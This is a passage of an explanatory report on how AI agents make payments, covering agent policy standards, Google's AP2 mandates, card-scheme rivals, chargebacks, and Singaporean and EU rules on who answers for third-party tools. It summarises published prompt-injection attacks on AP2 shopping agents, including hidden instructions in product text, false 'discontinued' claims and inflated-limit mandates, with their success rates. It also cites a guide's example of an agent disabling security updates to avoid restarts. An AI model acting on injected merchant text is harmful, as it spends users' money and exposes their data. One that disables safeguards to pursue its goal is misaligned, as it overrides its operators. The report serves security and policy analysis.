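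Two proposals for common policies then appeared within a week of each other. The Agent Control Standard launched on 27 May with a promise, in its launch statement on Business Wire, that no single company would own or control it. It has since joined OWASP's project on the security of generative AI, and OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes policies that work across agent frameworks. On 2 June, Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials and much the same aim.

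Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) lists IBM, KPMG, Geordie and the security company Zscaler among the specification's supporters. Microsoft is making the specification the policy layer of version 5.0 of its toolkit. This gives the specification an early advantage, but a firm whose vendors choose different standards would still have to maintain two sets of rules. AuthZEN could reduce the problem by letting different products query the same policy engine.

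In Microsoft's demonstration, one policy file stops an email agent from writing to outsiders, and programs written in two languages produce the same decision from it. The office manager's firm could likewise keep its printing rule if it changed the software that runs its assistant. Changing the accounting service would be harder, because the rule uses the name of that service's payment tool and treats amounts as dollars. If the new service's tool were called "create_transfer" and took amounts in cents, the default would block every payment until somebody rewrote the rule.

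## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed proof of what a user authorised

A firm can write rules for its own agent, but a shop that has never dealt with that agent can't see them or tell whether the agent followed them. The shop, the payment processor and the buyer's bank each need evidence they can check for themselves. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that supplies this evidence as signed records called mandates. According to IBM's *AI gets a wallet—now what?*, Google was working on it with more than 60 companies, including American Express and PayPal.

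The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026 and lets an agent complete a purchase while the user is away. Google released it when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) notes that the group still has to review and develop Google's contribution, so AP2 is not yet a finished standard.

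The protocol shows little sign of real use so far. In July, Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, found early pilots but no verified production deployment by a third party. A month later, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built their own test system for *Beyond the Mandate* because they could find no complete public one.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. One company can play several of them.

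| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product and puts the order together | The buyer's AI assistant |
| Merchant | Signs the order and checks that the agent may buy it | An online lamp shop |
| Credential provider | Holds the buyer's payment methods and releases a payment token | A digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment | The shop's payment company |
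| Trusted surface | Shows the buyer the terms and obtains approval | A confirmation screen in the wallet |

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. For the same reason, ordinary software must do all the checking, even at a company that uses agents for everything else.

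The checkout mandate authorises an order and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, where necessary, the card network, so the bank doesn't need to see what the buyer ordered. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the order that the merchant signed, so a thief can't attach the payment to a different order.

Each mandate can be either closed, covering one final order, or open, setting limits within which the agent may complete an order later. Version 0.1 used other names, and many descriptions of AP2 still refer to its "intent" and "cart" mandates.

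### Buying a lamp for at most $120

Suppose the office manager wants a desk lamp for her home and tells her assistant to spend no more than $120. The assistant finds one for $115, and the shop signs an order for it. The assistant drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which shows her the lamp, the shop and the price. She approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.

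The assistant sends the payment mandate to her wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token. The assistant then sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the checkout mandate with its own order and asks its processor to take the payment. The shop and the processor then each issue a signed receipt.

Now suppose the lamp she wants costs $140, and she asks the assistant to buy it if the price falls to $120 or less. Before she leaves, she approves a pair of open mandates, with limits like these in simplified notation:

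```
item: this lamp, quantity 1
merchant and payee: the lamp shop
amount: at most 12000 cents, US dollars
agent: the assistant's public key
expires: in 7 days
```

When the price drops to $118, the shop signs an order. The assistant signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The shop checks the item and the merchant, and the wallet checks the amount and the payee. If either can't confirm that the order meets a limit, it can ask for the manager to approve the purchase herself. Developers have to be careful with the amount, because the documentation defines the field in whole cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50.

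| Signed record | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The order | The shop signs at checkout | The shop signs at checkout |
| Open mandates | Not used | The trusted surface signs after she approves the limits |
| Closed mandates | The trusted surface signs after she approves the final order | The assistant signs after the price drops |
| Receipts | The shop and its processor sign after accepting or refusing | The shop and its processor sign after accepting or refusing |

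The open mandates do a similar job to the delegation tokens in NIST's model, but the current version of the protocol doesn't cover a shopping agent that passes its mandate to another agent. A valid mandate also doesn't oblige a shop to serve the agent, so Amazon could still refuse an agent that has one.

### What the records would prove in a dispute

| Problem | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
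| The assistant bought the wrong lamp | The shop can show that she approved that lamp | If the lamp was outside her limits, the mandates show that the shop should have refused it; if it was within them, they support the shop |
| The lamp cost $135 | The mandates show that she approved $135 | The mandates show that the wallet should have refused the payment |
| The shop's page misled the assistant | The mandates show that she approved the result | The mandates show a valid purchase if it was within her limits |

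When the manager is away, the $120 limit is part of a signed mandate and the wallet has to enforce it, but when she is present, it is only something she told the assistant. The closed mandates record the final price, so if she doesn't notice that the lamp costs $135, the signed evidence counts against her, and her original instruction may be recorded only in the assistant's chat history.

The misleading page is the hardest case in either mode. The signed order identifies the lamp and its price, but AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep the page the assistant read. The shop could change the page the next day, and the mandates would still be valid.

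The parties also hold different parts of the evidence. The merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate, the credential provider, network and processor may be able to supply the payment mandate, and the shopping agent may be able to supply both. The bank that decides a dispute might therefore know the amount but not the item, and AP2 has no automatic way for it to request the order. The manager is not listed as a source for either mandate, so she would have to rely on her assistant's vendor or the shop for a copy. The specification leaves others to decide how long to keep the records and how to use them in a dispute.

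Records can also point to the wrong company. Aviv and colleagues note that a marketplace may sign an order under its own name while a hidden seller sets the price and ships the goods. They add that data deletion requirements could destroy evidence before a dispute begins.

### Who really signed, and what they understood

According to IBM, Google executives said at the launch that the mandates create an audit trail that "answers the critical questions of authorization and authenticity". The protocol's documentation makes the more modest and more defensible claim that mandates are supporting evidence to help payment networks establish who is accountable.

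A signature proves that someone used a particular key. In one of AP2's two models, the key belongs to a credential the user holds, for example in a wallet. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the user the terms on its own trusted surface and signs with its own key. The second model is simpler because users don't need a credential in advance. But if a user says she never saw the terms, the main evidence against her comes from a company that may be partly at fault. AP2's rules forbid that company from letting the agent use the key without the trusted surface, but merchants have to trust that it complies.

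Even a genuine approval can cover terms the user didn't intend. Aviv and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for one camera costing no more than $50. A second agent is supposed to catch departures from the request, but an update has loosened its instructions. The merchant then claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming who will receive the money. The shopping agent copies this into an open mandate. The user sees the $80 ceiling, accepts the explanation and signs, and the merchant charges $80.

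Every signature in that purchase is valid. Aviv and colleagues suggest that the trusted surface should show the exact maximum, flag that the payee is unrestricted, and refuse any amount above the user's stated limit. This would be a considerable improvement if the limit reaches the trusted surface by a route the agent can't alter. A misled agent that supplies both the mandate and the "original" limit can change both.

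The camera attack is one of several from a larger analysis, which catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight of them high. The ratings assume that a deployer has added no protections, so they are most useful for deciding what to fix first.

### Tests with misleading shop pages

The first published attack on AP2 was a small test of version 0.1. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. The agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials when a product description contained hidden instructions, and in none of ten when it didn't. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials. Ten trials of one request can show that an attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it would work.

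Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2, using the purchase flow in which the user is present. The merchant controlled the text that the agent read. The sample agents run on small Gemini models by default.

| What the merchant's text made the agent do | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
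| Look up another user's payment method | 90% | 50 |
| Put an altered order in the cart | 56% | 50 |
| Choose a more expensive product | 73.3% | 90 |

These rates are for a persistent attacker. Louck and colleagues revised the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds. In the first round, those attacks succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time, respectively. The third rate comes from a newer model than the other two. The same attack succeeded 23.3% of the time on the older model.

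The first attack happens before there is an order, so no mandate can prevent it. Google has accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and is working on a fix. In the second attack, the cart no longer matches what the shop displayed. AP2's optional limits would stop much of this if developers used them, but the sample agent for purchases made with the user present leaves them empty. When Louck and colleagues applied the limits from the other sample agent to attacks on 27 models, a list of allowed payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect the money. A price ceiling stopped all 534 inflated charges but let through 597 extra items that didn't change the total. AP2's limit on items should catch those, since it rejects an order containing anything extra, but Louck and colleagues didn't test it.

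The third attack most seriously challenges the idea that signatures settle responsibility. The merchant's text makes a factual claim rather than giving the agent instructions. When the claim is that the cheaper product has been discontinued, for example, the agent buys a more expensive one. The order contains a real product at its displayed price. Louck and colleagues ran extra checks comparing the signed order with the shop's listing for 68 of these purchases, and caught none.

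A better model can help. The third attack succeeded in only 1.2% of trials with Claude Opus 5, which often avoided it by checking the claim with the merchant. Across the 17 Google models, the success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. But a shop or bank cannot tell from a mandate which model chose the product.

Louck and colleagues therefore propose asking the user before the agent buys the more expensive of two products that fit the request. This rule flagged all 68 misled purchases. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for premium products, all of those that stated no budget. A stated budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount, which makes the rule less useful for the manager. If a false claim led her assistant to choose a $115 lamp over an $80 one, the assistant would buy it without asking her because the price is within her $120 limit.

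### Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI's schemes

AP2 has several rivals, although they solve somewhat different problems.

| Scheme | How it identifies the agent | How it records consent |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | An open mandate names the agent's key | The user or the agent's provider signs mandates |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its web requests, and Visa lists it in a directory | The cardholder approves with a Payment Passkey |
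| Mastercard Agent Pay | A payment token ties the agent to one user | A companion framework, Verifiable Intent, records what the user approved |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | The AI platform connects to the shop with its own credentials | The buyer confirms in the chat, and a payment token limits the merchant and amount |

Visa's scheme is ahead of AP2 in public use. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that in July Visa announced live purchases from four European merchants, with more than 30 card issuers taking part. Mastercard presents its tokens as an extension of the technology that already keeps card numbers from merchants. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, as OpenAI and Stripe first published it, is the simplest for a shop that already uses Stripe, but its token sets a spending limit and doesn't include a signed statement of what the buyer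 wanted.

Some of these can work together. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has also given it to FIDO. FIDO's technology chief, Nishant Kaushik, says that AP2 standardises how users define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence. A shop could use Visa's directory to recognise an agent and an AP2 mandate to check its order.

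For now, a merchant that wants customers from every major AI platform will probably have to support more than one scheme. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that Ant International, a payments company, is working with Visa and Mastercard to make their protocols interoperable. AP2 also lets a merchant delegate its checks to a payment processor, so a small lamp shop would most likely never handle a mandate itself.

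### Who pays for the wrong lamp

When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the card issuer can take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, the ordinary rules for online card payments still apply to agent purchases. The merchant bears the loss unless it wins the dispute or the payment used an authenticated method that makes the issuer responsible for fraud. Chargeflow sells chargeback services to merchants, so it has a reason to emphasise their risk.

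Chargeflow also reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for what a registered agent provider does on their behalf. The rules don't include a separate procedure for disputes about agents. TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* adds that none of the standard reasons for a dispute covers an agent that misunderstood its instructions. The manager could still complain that the lamp never arrived or didn't match its description. If the assistant chose the wrong lamp, her case under these rules would be weak, and a signed mandate would weaken it further.

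American Express is more generous to cardholders. It has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Chargeflow notes that the promise doesn't specify how American Express will treat the merchant, and that no card rule makes the agent's vendor pay.

Chargeflow reports that, as of November 2026, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written specifically for purchases by agents, though the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first. General consumer law still matters. In the US, cardholders owe at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, but that protection doesn't cover a purchase by someone they authorised to use the card. The manager's mandate would be good evidence that she had authorised the assistant, even if she hadn't wanted the lamp it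 bought.

Consumers in the EU and the UK can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so they could often undo the purchase without anyone having to examine the mandates or decide whether the assistant misunderstood. That right doesn't cover flights or concert tickets for a fixed date, which may be among the purchases people most want to leave to an agent.

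## The six-agency guide, Singapore's framework and the EU AI Act: who answers for a third party's tool

Consumer law may let the office manager return a lamp she bought for herself, but it won't recover money that her firm's assistant sent to a fraudster. One company supplied the assistant, another supplied the payment tool and a stranger wrote the skill, so the firm would have to work out which company should have prevented the payment. Three official texts are relevant. Six cyber security agencies published a joint guide on 1 May 2026, and Singapore has had a framework for companies since January, but both are advisory. The EU's AI Act, which legislators amended in July, is binding.

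### What the six agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two US agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guide sorts the risks of agents into five classes.

| Risk class | What goes wrong | Example in the guide |
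|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An email assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | Somebody sets the system up badly | The system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an outdated approval |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent that should keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
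| Structural | A failure spreads through connected agents and tools | An agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't show where the error began |

The agencies' example of a confused deputy is close to the invoice task. An organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

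The organisation had considered that tool low-risk. On its own it may well have been, but it was connected to an agent that could approve payments. A firm that rates its tools one at a time can miss this danger. A calendar tool, for example, deserves more scrutiny when the agent that reads its output can also move money.

For third-party components, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking where each one comes from, keeping a registry of trusted ones, and limiting agents to an approved list of tools and versions that somebody regularly re-verifies. They also point buyers to the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. Because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, the agencies want tool descriptions in a standard format without sales language.

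The agencies advise organisations to keep human-readable logs of which tools an agent used and what they returned, and a unified log of exchanges between agents. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies acknowledge that such logs can be huge and repetitive, and that tools may operate where an organisation cannot monitor them. The manager's firm could follow all of this advice and still not know what the accounting service did after it received the call.

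The guide covers responsibility only briefly. The agencies say organisations should define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors, but they don't say which company should bear it. They address their advice to developers, vendors and operators of agents and include no separate section for companies that only make tools, so the accounting service could reasonably conclude that most of the guide doesn't apply to it.

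### Low-risk tasks and actual use

The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations consider reducing or dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. Yet the guide opens by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". If that is right, some organisations already use agents for much riskier tasks than the agencies advise, including in sectors the agencies help to protect.

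The guide gives no figures for this use. Stein's count of MCP servers that can execute payments shows that riskier tools are available, but not that companies rely on them. Some company examples in Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) show this use in more detail, although companies that volunteer for a government publication are probably more careful than most.

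One is Dayos, which sells software for automating business processes and uses an agent for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
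| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

This is close to what the agencies have in mind, but much depends on the meaning of "low-risk", which they don't define. Dayos treats a password reset as minor and fully reversible, while Salesforce made its agents ask for human confirmation before resetting a password. Confirmation gives no protection if the person asked to confirm is an attacker who requested the reset. Dayos audits a sample of these actions every two weeks, and the company can reverse a reset then, but not whatever the attacker did with the account in the meantime.

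A low-risk task can also involve sensitive data. Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where its clients' wealth came from. The agents make no decisions and people check their work, so they have little autonomy. But they read tax submissions and property documents, which are sensitive. A strict reading of the six agencies' advice would rule this out.

Much of the guide would be unnecessary if everyone followed that advice. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and fresh credentials for privileged ones, which makes sense only if they expect some agents to be able to take such actions. They present the restriction as suitable until security practices and standards mature, so it is perhaps best read as a starting point. The manager's firm could let the assistant compare invoices with purchase orders and leave the payments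 to the manager.

### Singapore keeps the deployer accountable

Singapore's minister for digital development launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with an update on 5 June, after more than 60 companies had commented on the original.

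IMDA's advice to organisations has four dimensions. The first is to assess risks and limit them in advance, for instance by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools. The second is to make people meaningfully accountable, which covers the division of responsibilities and human approval. The third is technical controls, including tests before launch and monitoring afterwards. The fourth is to give users information and training so that they can act responsibly.

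The framework's second dimension covers other companies' tools. It describes a chain of six roles. Version 1.5 made the platform provider a separate role from the company that builds the finished agent.

| Role | In the invoice task | What IMDA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the assistant's model | What its contracts require |
| Platform provider | The company whose platform the assistant's vendor built on | What its contracts require |
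| Tooling provider | The accounting service | What its contracts require, ideally including narrow credentials and logs of tool calls |
| System provider | The assistant's vendor | What its contracts require, ideally including disclosure of what the agent can do and how it handles data |
| Deployer | The manager's firm | To remain accountable, set limits and approvals, and settle the other companies' duties by contract |
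| End user | The manager | To follow the firm's rules, attend training and report problems |

The duties fall mainly on the deployer, although the roles look like a division of labour. IMDA tells the firm to ask the accounting service for logs, and to reconsider if the answer is no, but it doesn't directly tell the service to keep logs. If the service refuses, the firm could find another supplier, build its own tool or give the agent a narrower task.

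Large companies can do this. The drug maker MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system. Vendors have tested their agents there, but nobody may have tested what happens when one vendor's agent acts in another's product. The office manager's firm lacks MSD's bargaining power, so it will get the accounting service's standard terms, and it can't build its own accounting service. Its only realistic choice is to narrow the agent's task, for example by giving it read-only access.

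IMDA is more specific about responsibility inside an organisation. At PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft internal reports, one person answers for whether the task suits an agent. A risk team advises on controls, the developers manage changes to the models and tools, and the staff who use the drafts check them. Assigning changes to the developers is sensible, because staff who see only the finished draft can't be expected to notice that a tool has changed.

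IMDA suggests human approval for payments because they are hard to reverse. It also describes a looser arrangement in which the agent needs approval only above a set amount. Version 1.5 adds monitoring of how often approvers override the agent and how quickly they respond. If the manager approves sixty requests in two minutes, the firm has good evidence that she isn't reading them. Such monitoring would give a deployer some warning of the consent fatigue that NIST describes.

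### What Article 25(4) requires

The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes these definitions from the Act. In the invoice task, the assistant's vendor is the provider and the manager's firm is the deployer. The manager is neither when she buys a lamp for her home, because the purchase is personal.

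The accounting service doesn't fit either definition if it only offers a payment tool, but Article 25(4) covers it as a supplier. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated in" that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

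The July amendments changed this paragraph very little. The older wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* reproduces, already covered tools and had the same exemption for open-source tools, but it didn't mention AI models separately.

The timetable changed much more under the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 25 is in Chapter III, on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* says that chapter's requirements will apply to high-risk agents from either 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the earlier date is for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. The later date is for AI in products that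 already have EU safety rules. Until the relevant date, a company that supplies tools for high-risk agents has no duty under Article 25(4) to sign a written agreement.

The paragraph exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. In the Act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages developers of exempt tools to document them anyway.

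There is a good case for the exemption, because somebody who publishes a free currency converter can't negotiate with every company that uses it and might stop publishing if the law required them to negotiate. But the provider may then have no promise of help with the tools it knows least about. Many packages in public catalogues could qualify, but that depends on their licence rather than their price, so a free hosted service with closed code doesn't qualify.

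Written agreements would have done little to stop the malicious tools on npm and ClawHub, because the publishers would have signed any terms or disappeared. Agreements are more useful when an honest supplier knows something the provider doesn't, such as that a payment tool will accept any account number.

### When an invoice agent is high-risk

Article 25(4) applies only to high-risk systems, and an invoice agent usually won't be one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of agent to the EU laws they trigger. Its finance category includes an agent that extracts data from invoices, compares it with purchase orders and triggers payment. The paper lists data protection law for such an agent, and classes it as high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness. The high-risk rules would therefore not cover an agent that pays the printing supplier, but they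 could cover one that decides which individual customers may pay in instalments.

This boundary is less stable for agents than for most software, because classification depends partly on the purpose the provider intends, and a general assistant can have almost any purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission proposed to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the draft also covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

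If the Commission keeps this approach, the vendor of the manager's assistant could either restrict the assistant's intended use, consistently in every document, or accept the high-risk duties, including agreements with its tool suppliers. Most vendors would presumably restrict the use.

Restricting a system's use would move some of the risk to customers. Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The original vendor normally has to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the amended *Article 25* removes that duty if the vendor clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. If the firm started using its invoice assistant to assess customers' credit, it could take on the provider's full duties, need its own agreements with the tool suppliers,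 and have no right to the vendor's help.

### Whether a tool chosen mid-task is "integrated"

Article 25(4) is easiest to apply when a developer builds a known tool into a product. If an agent instead finds a tool during a task and uses it only once, it is hard to call that tool integrated.

The text doesn't require integration, however, since its wording is "used or integrated". If "used" covered only tools that developers had built in, the word would add nothing. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, takes the duty to cover any third party whose input is used or integrated in a high-risk system, and the open-source exemption to be the only one. The exemption itself supports this broad reading. People often take open-source tools from public sites without contacting the publisher, and there would be less need to exempt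 those publishers if the duty applied only to companies that had already agreed to do business with the provider.

There are also arguments for the narrower reading. A written agreement requires two parties who know about each other, and it has to exist early enough to help the provider comply. If an agent discovers a company's server and uses it within minutes, the company has no time to sign one. It is also debatable whether the printing supplier "supplies" its web portal to the assistant's vendor merely because the manager's assistant opens it.

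Legal writers have given more attention to the related question of whether choosing tools during a task changes the system itself. The Act calls some changes after launch "substantial modifications", which can require a fresh assessment and can turn whoever made the change into the provider. Adam Leon Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a summary of the paper he wrote with Nannini and others, says that choosing from a documented catalogue of tools is not a substantial modification. The law firm Bristows, in *Spotlight on agentic AI*, adds the condition that the provider foresaw, tested and assessed this behaviour beforehand. The firm considers emergent drift, meaning unplanned changes in the agent's behaviour, the most critical case.

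This suggests, without settling what Article 25(4) means, that a careful provider would give a high-risk agent a fixed catalogue of tools, test the agent with every tool in it, and sign an agreement with each supplier that isn't exempt. The agent could still choose among those tools as it worked. Nannini and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the Act's other requirements. They consider an exhaustive inventory of an agent's actions, data flows and connected systems to be the provider's basic task, and conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently comply. An agent that can use any tool it finds on the web would probably break the Act's other rules, whether or not the tool counted as "integrated".

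Article 25(4) concerns agreements between the provider and its suppliers, which leaves a gap when the customer adds the tools. If the manager's firm connects its own accounting service to the assistant, the vendor may not know which service it is, and the firm isn't a party to any agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and its AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for suppliers. Both would be more useful if they covered tools that the customer connects.

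### The wrong payment under each text

Suppose the manager's firm is in the EU and the assistant has paid the fraudster. Hidden text in the invoice misled the assistant, but two tools, neither of them malicious, made the fraud easier. The free skill's instructions were to take bank details from the invoice, and the accounting service's payment tool accepted any account number.

| Company | Six-agency guide | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act, if the assistant were high-risk |
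|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Should have limited the assistant's access and perhaps not let it pay at all | Accountable for the payment | Deployer |
| The assistant's vendor | Should have vetted third-party tools and made human approval possible | Owes the firm what their contract says | Provider, which needs an agreement with the accounting company if its tool is used in the system |
| The accounting company | No separate advice for it as a toolmaker | Owes the firm what their contract says | Must agree in writing what information and help it will give the vendor |
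| The skill's author | None, because others should have vetted the skill | Probably has no contract with the firm, which should have reconsidered using the skill | Exempt if the skill has an open-source licence |

Both sets of advice would count against the firm because it let an agent make a payment without human approval, using a skill that nobody had properly reviewed. A manager might have stopped the payment after seeing a short request that showed the account was new. IMDA recommends requests like this, which make the risk clear without obscuring it with raw data.

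The last column probably wouldn't apply, since an agent that only pays invoices isn't normally high-risk. Even if it did, an Article 25(4) agreement covers information and assistance, and the paragraph has no rule on who compensates whom. The firm would have to rely on its contracts and ordinary law such as negligence. Nannini and colleagues list the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that affect agent providers, but only individuals can claim compensation under it.

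An agreement could still help indirectly, because a dispute would start from a document instead of guesses about what each company understood. If the accounting company had told the assistant's vendor in writing that its tool didn't check account numbers, the vendor would have trouble claiming it couldn't have known. If the accounting company had promised to explain this and hadn't, the vendor could point to the broken promise.

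The firm would also need records. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* recommends logging what the agent requested, what actually happened, and which versions of the model and policy were active. The vendor's log of requests would show the fraudster's account number, but not whether the payment went through. It also wouldn't show that the payment tool had no check for new accounts, which the firm would need to prove against the accounting company.

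### Whether the deployer should answer alone

The argument for holding the deployer responsible is first that the firm chose to use an agent, connected its accounts and benefited from the time saved. It also knew things that nobody else did, such as which suppliers it uses and what a normal printing bill looks like. A toolmaker can't foresee every agent that will call its tool. The accounting service's payment function may be safe when a bookkeeper uses it but dangerous when the user is an agent that reads strangers' email.

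Making one company responsible also gives outsiders someone to complain to. If the assistant had sent a customer's personal data to the fraudster, the customer would not know which model, skill or payment tool was involved. The firm could deal with the customer first and pursue its suppliers afterwards. Without a rule like this, each company can blame the next. At an International Telecommunication Union workshop, the privacy director Zoltán Précsényi called this "hot potato tossing" and showed a slide on which one party after another apologises that it "just bought the tool", built it or trained the model.

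A deployer often answers for things it can't control. Gardhouse and colleagues cite US experience in which software companies shifted responsibility for managing risks onto their users, and warn that this undermines safety when those responsible lack practical control. They observe that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers understand the setting better. Agents widen this gap in knowledge. The manager's firm couldn't inspect the assistant's model, the accounting service's code or the printing supplier's agent, and few office managers would know which questions to ask.

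Sharing responsibility can also reduce duplicated work. If the accounting company required confirmation for every new payee, it would protect all its customers at once, including those unaware of prompt injection. Otherwise, thousands of small firms would each have to write the same rule, and some would get it wrong. The same reasoning favours fixing some problems in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of stopping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data, which a model developer can do more reliably than each company that builds on the model.

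But Gardhouse and colleagues accept that a model provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines its model with particular tools. They also doubt that duties to disclose information are enough when many companies each hold a small part of the responsibility. That is a fair criticism of Article 25(4), because a vendor can learn about every tool separately under an agreement without anyone having to examine how the skill, the mailbox and the payment function work together. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* concludes more broadly that neither EU nor US law provides a complete framework, and that tool calls made during a task make it harder to see what an agent does.

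The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate whom the victim can turn to from who bears the final cost. The firm could answer to its customers for what its agent does, as in Singapore's framework, while each supplier owed the firm whatever only that supplier can provide. The accounting company would owe a payee check, notice of changes to the tool and a record of what the tool did with each call. The assistant's vendor would have to test the agent with the tools it recommends. MSD can leave these duties to contracts because it can refuse a bad one, but the office manager's firm would need a law or an industry standard to set a minimum.

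Free tools are the hardest to fit into this arrangement. The skill's author earned nothing, made no promise to the firm and may be a student. Making such authors pay for other people's losses would drive many away, and few could pay anyway. The catalogue that distributes the skill, or the vendor whose assistant installs it with one click, is better able to check it and absorb a loss. But if catalogues had to pay for every bad skill, they would probably accept far fewer skills overall, and the firm might have to write its own payment instructions.
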